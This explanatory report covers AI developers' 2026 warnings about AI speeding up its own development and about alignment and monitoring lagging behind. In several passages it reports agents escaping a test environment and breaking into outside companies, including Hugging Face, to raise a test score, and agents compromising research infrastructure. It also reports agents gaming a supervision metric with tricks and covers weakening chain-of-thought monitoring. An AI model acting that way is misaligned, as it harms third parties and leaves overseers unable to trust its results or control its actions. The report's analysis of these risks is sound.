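# Why AI developers are concerned about how fast AI capabilities are growing

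## What AI developers are worried about, and the terms needed to follow them

In this report, "AI developers" means the companies that build the most capable AI models and the people who work there. They spent much of 2026 warning publicly that their models were improving too fast. The most prominent warnings came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. More than a thousand of their colleagues and competitors signed a joint letter on the subject.

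The warnings differ in tone and recommendations, but they share a concern that AI models' abilities may grow faster than people learn to make the models safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for slower improvement "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". OpenAI's leaders had already said in June that they wanted the world to be able to slow development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

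This worry is about capabilities improving faster than safety methods (the techniques for aligning, monitoring, testing and safeguarding models). If safety methods improved just as quickly, most of the argument would no longer apply. The argument can hold even if today's models are not very dangerous and fast progress is not bad in itself. Supporting it takes evidence about both rates of improvement. Developers have many measurements of capabilities, but nobody has a comparable scale for safety methods. The case that safety methods lag is based mostly on incidents, particular tests and the judgement of the people who work on them.

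### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest reached so far. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network goes through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the network can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

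Developers track this stage with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

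Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This turns a text predictor into a model that can work through a problem. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI became confident in mid-2023 that it could train such "reasoning models" at scale, when an internal project called RLSlow gave its first results. The models learned to form chains of thought, which are reasoning steps written out before the answer. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand in either stage. Pachocki describes modern AI as "grown more than designed", as quoted in The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

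Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Compute requires specialised chips, electricity and time. Running a finished model uses compute too, and a company can choose to use that compute to have its models do AI research.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and to the compute and data used to train it. Over a very wide range, multiplying the compute by ten lowers the loss by a roughly constant proportion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues, put that proportion at about a tenth. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's loss before they pay to train it. The formula also implies diminishing returns, since each further cut of a tenth takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A scaling law alone gives no reason to expect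 progress to accelerate. Budgets would have to grow faster, or researchers would have to find methods that get a better model out of the same compute, which is work that AI systems may be about to take over.

Developers can learn little from loss about which tasks a model can do. They learn more from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Models' scores on it rose from the low single digits to near 100% in two years, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. Developers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer measure improvement, which happens soonest where progress is fastest.

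### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to hold to human values in new situations. New situations are most of the difficulty, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader scores highly in the situations that developers thought to include. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Alignment and distrust*, Pachocki calls generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" because more capable machines work in surroundings less and less like their training, and people cannot be sure how they will act there. Misalignment is the failure to achieve alignment. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or ability.

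Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own more capable successors. People use the term both strictly and loosely, which explains some statements that look contradictory. In its June report, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that could develop its successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet". In September, Amodei applied it to AI doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of models, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, because a company whose models write most of its code is moving faster than before, while people still choose the research questions and judge the results.

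Self-improvement and misalignment are more dangerous together. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that is not clearly aligned. A flaw in one system could pass to the successor it trains, and people would have less time to notice it with each round.

### From the 2023 letters to the proposals of 2026

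Calls to slow AI down predate this concern among its developers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signers included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and their laboratories continued their work.

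Those same three heads, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, did sign a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. The signatories, who also included Bengio and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no policy and did not mention how fast AI was advancing.

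So in 2023 the leading developers accepted that there was a danger but declined to pause. Amodei has since argued that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, he says, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, he argues, so researchers could now learn from the extra time. This is a reasonable explanation for changing his mind, though a critic could answer that it also excuses three years of building at full speed.

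The statements of 2026 came quickly:

- June 4: Anthropic published its report on recursive self-improvement, with the disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it also became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated means of pausing.
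- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, among them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in order to score higher on a cybersecurity test.
- July 28: employees of several AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 6: Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
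- Mid-September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan that begins with outside evaluators working inside each company.
- November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and again rejected a general pause. Later that month Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits that could rest partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026).
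- November 30: Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted that idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose where that limit should sit or who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed.

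Within six months the subject had moved from whether anyone might need to slow down to which number should trigger it.

### The letter of July 28

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the broadest support of any of these documents, and people on every side overstate what it says. It asks only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

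The argument for the request starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can say how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option to take more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist.

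The signatories ask for the ability to slow or pause AI development later, but they don't ask anyone to do so now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it succeeded because people could sign it without believing that it was time to act and without endorsing any particular view of the danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he adds that the drafters deliberately left the scale of the danger vague.

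The letter launched with 1,134 signatures. In a plain-text copy of that day's list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day and had reached 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence, had signed.

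The signatories are unusually senior. Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. At OpenAI, Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed. Other signatories include Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the effort, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

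The numbers look smaller as a share of all staff. Mowshowitz reprints an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the first evening by each company's headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Those headcounts include sales, legal and office staff, and one day is a short time to collect names, so the figures do not show that the other employees disagree. The shares are too low to treat the letter as a vote of the industry, but it is good evidence that many of the people who direct frontier research take the risk seriously, especially at Anthropic, where almost half the signatures came from.

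Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, officially endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Anthropic tied its support to its own June research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, however, attacked the rival laboratories for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief AI scientist signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

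The signatories also disagree in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the approach of AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants a coordinated slowdown in order "to survive". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan made in advance is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Schulman would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. They all agree that preparation is worthwhile, which is a much weaker claim than Gao's.

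### The developers' three reasons, and the points in dispute

Developers give three reasons for expecting the gap between capabilities and safety to widen. First, AI now speeds up its own development, which Amodei names as the main cause of a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer of 2026. Second, safety methods lag behind. Researchers cannot yet make sure that a model will behave well in new situations, and Pachocki reports that reading a model's chain of thought, one of the main ways of checking, is becoming less reliable. Third, the rest of society needs time to adapt its laws, regulations and defences against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in June that policy "moves very slowly".

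Critics dispute different parts of this case. Some disputes are about whether growth is really accelerating or only appears to on certain scales, and whether developers can predict what their next model will be able to do. Even Anthropic leaves open whether the acceleration will last. Its June report includes a scenario, which the company considers unlikely, in which progress flattens because chips and electricity run short or because more compute and data do not produce good research judgement. People also interpret the behaviour of current models in opposite ways. Amodei sees the July incident as a preview of the catastrophe that more capable models could cause, but concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

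Critics have also questioned the proposed remedy. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the executives who signed that "they could just stop". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to the remedy being proposed by the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

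## The case that AI is beginning to speed up its own development

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Developers are concerned first about a more modest version of this idea. They think today's models, with people still in charge, already do enough AI research to speed up the development of the next one. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as researchers using new tools in work they still direct.

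Anthropic made a detailed case for the first reading in June. Most progress in AI comes from repeating a cycle of small steps. Someone chooses a question, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next. Big ideas, such as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, fix what breaks and try again. An AI that does most of those steps speeds up the cycle even if it never produces a big idea, because each person can direct much more work. The faster cycle produces better models, which can do more of the steps.

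How strong this argument is depends on which steps AI can do now, and how well.

### Writing the code

Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic. The company disclosed in June that Claude's share was more than 80% as of May 2026, counting only merged lines, which are those accepted into the shared code that runs its products and research. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they count scripts and experimental code.

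The volume of code has grown too. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code, not just suggest it, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it doesn't account for the code's quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

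In March 2026 the company also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks it was much lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes two things "four times" could mean. It could mean that AI helps as much as if everyone worked at four times their normal speed at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt would then expect fully automated AI research years sooner. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is much less impressive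 because people now take on tasks they would once have skipped. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55 times in the first sense.

Anthropic reports that in April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on it, so although the clean-up was useful, it did not advance the company's research by four years.

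### Running experiments and reading the results

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise in running experiments. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

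These multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic cautions against reading them as speed-ups of real training runs. A person with more than a day could also exceed 4 times. But the exercise is good evidence that, when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success, models have gone in a year from doing roughly what a person could do in an afternoon to doing far more.

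OpenAI has described similar work across its whole research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached a goal it set the previous autumn, to build an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

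By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day. The data don't show that, because OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

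The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's compute also grew a great deal over the same period, so agents can't explain all of the increase. Willison (2026), who writes about software development, saw nothing unusual in the rising use of agents, since OpenAI's researchers had started using them in 2026 "like pretty much everyone else".

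Agents also do a growing share of the work of diagnosing failed experiments. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

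People still intervene often in agents' work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort agents' tasks by how long a person would have needed for them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, which limits how many agents one researcher can usefully direct. Success rates were rising, however. At Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

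### Deciding what to try next

Models are weakest at this step, and the evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

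Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. The researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It shows that the models are getting better at recovering from other people's mistakes, but not that they could choose the research direction themselves.

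The most ambitious test covered the whole cycle. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in AI safety: how well can a weak model supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers let a small, weak model teach a larger one, then measured how much of the larger model's potential the teaching brought out. If *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and *s* its score after training on the weak teacher's answers, then

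performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A score of 0 means that the strong model performs no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that learning from the weak teacher did not reduce the strong model's performance at all. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. They used a total of 800 agent-hours, far more time than two people have in a week, but this cost only about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

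The agents' best method also did well on tasks they had not worked on, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model much larger than those in the experiment, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suspects that the trial was too simple, but concedes that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, which few research questions have.

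Humans therefore still choose the research questions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Output of every kind grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. Anthropic reports the same gap and doubts that it will last. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then learned to, and they might also learn research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

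### How much faster research goes when people write eight times the code

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code can't mean eight times the research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what it does mean. Kwa (2026) borrowed a standard formula that economists use for production with more than one input:

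*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

Here *Y* is a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work (thinking, reading, planning, talking) and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. Suppose AI helps only with code, so *C* grows eightfold and *N* stays the same. Output is then multiplied by 8^β. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8.

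Extra code may be of little use without more thinking to go with it, so Kwa also tried a more general formula, and the estimate hardly changed. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers with a fast coding assistant will shift their time towards the other work. They would then write eight times the code only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster, and their total output would be 2.75 times higher. If the two replace each other easily, researchers will code nearly all day, so coding needs to be only about 4 times faster to produce eight times the code, and output rises about 3.1 times. In another version, Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

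The assumptions about people and code are weaker than the mathematics. The conclusion depends on how much of their time researchers spent coding, and Kwa acknowledges that half is a rough figure. Since 8^(1/3) is 2, output more than doubles only if coding took up more than a third of researchers' time. Anthropic's line count also doesn't separate researchers from people who build products.

AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, the true increase in code falls to about 4.4 times and the gain in output to about 2 times. Other new code has little value, such as a web page that displays a project's tasks, which nobody would have built by hand. Redwood Research had already argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers'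 productivity may less than double, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. People may also do too much coding with AI because they enjoy it.

Each of these objections alone might not overturn Kwa's conclusion, but their effects multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains has little value, an eightfold increase in code shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

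A controlled trial would be the obvious way to settle this, but METR can no longer run a reliable one. In its early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. By early 2026, many developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) concluded that its study was missing the people and tasks that gain most from AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge estimated how long seven METR staff would have taken without AI on tasks they had done with it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but they covered only tasks that people chose to give to an agent. METR (2026) has also surveyed technical workers, asking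 separately about the speed and value of their work, but this kind of self-report proved unreliable in the early-2025 trial.

Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up each researcher's work would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula raises the speed-up in people's work to the power 0.55 to get the speed-up in research. Greenblatt then assumes that research drives two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs drive the rest. The formula gives the following results for the three estimates above.

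| Estimate of how much faster people work | Speed-up in people's work | Speed-up in AI research | Speed-up in AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 (Redwood Research) | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 (Kwa) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Staff poll at face value, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With Kwa's figure of 2.5, that range implies that overall progress was 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as before. So by the middle of 2026 AI was probably speeding up its own development by a useful amount, but far less than eightfold. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the effect was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. By November, however, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice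 as fast on well-specified tasks.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have given less detailed figures. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported that by October Pichai thought the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google should track productivity and quality instead. That is sensible, because the share can't rise above 100%, and once AI writes nearly all the code, it doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

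In January 2026 Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users had gained 80% in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). At about that time Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level, which by Kwa's first formula means about 1.6 times the output. Meta has many engineers who do no AI research, so the two companies' gains are closer than they look. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote of "glimpses" of Meta's AI systems improving themselves and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. In July 2026 Meta described agents that judge the quality of posts and test changes to its recommendation systems, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results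 Conference Call* (2026). Those agents speed up work on Meta's products, which is different from speeding up the development of the next frontier model.

The industry is nevertheless spending as if the effect will grow. Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026) reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has described this unprecedented capital spending as essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, has joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement.

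### Why developers see a danger and not only a gain

OpenAI hopes that automated research will make AI cheaper and help solve alignment, but it wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Before the warnings of 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed machine learning research as one of four areas where severe risk from future models is most likely, together with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

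Faster development is dangerous partly because it leaves people less time to check each generation of models. Suppose a company needs three months of testing and use to find out how a model misbehaves. If models are a year apart, researchers can correct the fault before they train the successor, but if models are three months apart, the successor is finished by the time anyone understands the fault and may already be helping to build another.

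Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, because Claude writes it faster than people can read it. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they merge. This helps, since a retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But it also means that AI increasingly checks AI's work, and people may lose track of what they have built. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

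A flaw can also pass from one model to its successor. A model that does AI research may write its successor's training data, the graders that score it during reinforcement learning and the tests it has to pass. If the model slightly favours answers that look right over answers that are right, each of these can pass on the habit, even if no model intends it. The habit may then be stronger in the successor, and the tests may be worse at detecting it. Anthropic describes a possible outcome in which rare misalignment in today's models grows more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control. It also considers the opposite possibility, in which well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed. Independent tests could stop a flaw from spreading if the people who write them keep up with the models.

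The experiment on weak supervision showed this problem on a small scale. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In coding, an agent ran the programs that the model was supposed to assess and read off the answers. Both tricks raised the score for supervision without any supervision. The researchers caught and disqualified them, but in a larger project where nobody examined the methods, the same tricks could have been mistaken for progress on safety. Anthropic also worries about an "alien science", in which models' ideas become too hard for people to verify.

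Automation may also help capabilities research more than safety research. In its technical account of the experiment, Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded. Much of capabilities research involves such problems, such as making a program run faster. Alignment research more often deals with questions that have no agreed score, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. If AI speeds up both fields but helps capabilities more, safety research will fall further behind even as it accelerates.

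Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument could still hold if each generation is safe enough to help secure the next, but that is in doubt. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues instead for building AI to do research with people rather than replace them. Pachocki wants something similar, and he thinks the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved in improving AI.

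OpenAI's attempts to restrict this work in July and August show how difficult it can be to hold back. On July 20, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train models, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, it further restricted its new Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving computing power to other models.

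## The case that alignment and monitoring are falling behind

Faster AI development is more worrying if researchers can't make each new model safe just as quickly, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI doubts that they can. In his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, he describes how developers try to align their models and check the results, and he finds both methods inadequate. OpenAI's own plan has these weaknesses, and the company is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because, he writes, it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

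### Why nobody can check a model by reading its design

Pachocki calls AI grown more than designed because developers choose a network's layout, data and training objective, but not the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the network, in work he compares to neuroscience, but they can't fully describe what the whole system does. He regards large training runs as experiments. The results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and become harder to interpret as models become more capable.

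Developers therefore have to shape a model's behaviour through training and then check it from outside. Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it. This includes knowing whose instructions take priority and trying to work out what people want. Value alignment means the AI holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, its surroundings are unfamiliar, or someone is trying to mislead it.

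Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent deletes the only backups. The agent pursued the stated goal, but one with better values would have asked first. Pachocki concedes that the boundary between goal alignment and value alignment is blurry, because anyone who really cares about a goal also tries to infer the intent behind it. Still, customers notice poor goal alignment almost immediately because the product doesn't do what they ask, while poor value alignment may not show until an unusual situation arises. When Pachocki talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

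The central difficulty is getting models to generalize to situations unlike their training. Such situations become more common as models grow more capable and as the world around them changes quickly. A model trained today will have to deal with many other AI systems, some of which did not exist when its developers wrote its training exercises. Pachocki adds that future models must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

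Even a small amount of training can generalize badly. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* reports that Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI gave a language model narrow training in 2025, and the model began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment". Researchers have no satisfactory theory for predicting such effects, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

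### Two ways of training for alignment, and how each fails

Developers mostly use two kinds of alignment training. In the first, which is part of reinforcement learning, the company writes a document describing how the model should behave (OpenAI calls it a specification, Anthropic a constitution). As the model practises tasks, a grader, usually another AI, compares its actions with the document and gives more reward to those that fit. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case, and today's assistants depend on it.

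This method has limited coverage because the grader can only reward good behaviour in situations that come up in training, and only when it recognises the behaviour as good or bad. In all other cases, good behaviour depends on how well the model generalizes from its training. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, had apparently learned a particular prohibition without learning the principle behind it. They did not try to manipulate people into giving them access, but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

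The other method uses pretraining. A pretrained model has learned from text by and about all sorts of people, so it can write as a conscientious doctor or as a swindler. Developers can add training data that encourages good behaviour, or steer the model towards what it has already learned that resembles a well-behaved character. This could cover far more situations than a grader can, because a character includes many habits that developers don't have to list.

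However, further training can undo it. If developers take a model whose reasoning is generally decent and repeatedly reward it for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn to distort its reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Pachocki describes this as reasoning "in a motivated way" and thinks it probably contributed to recent security incidents with another company's model.

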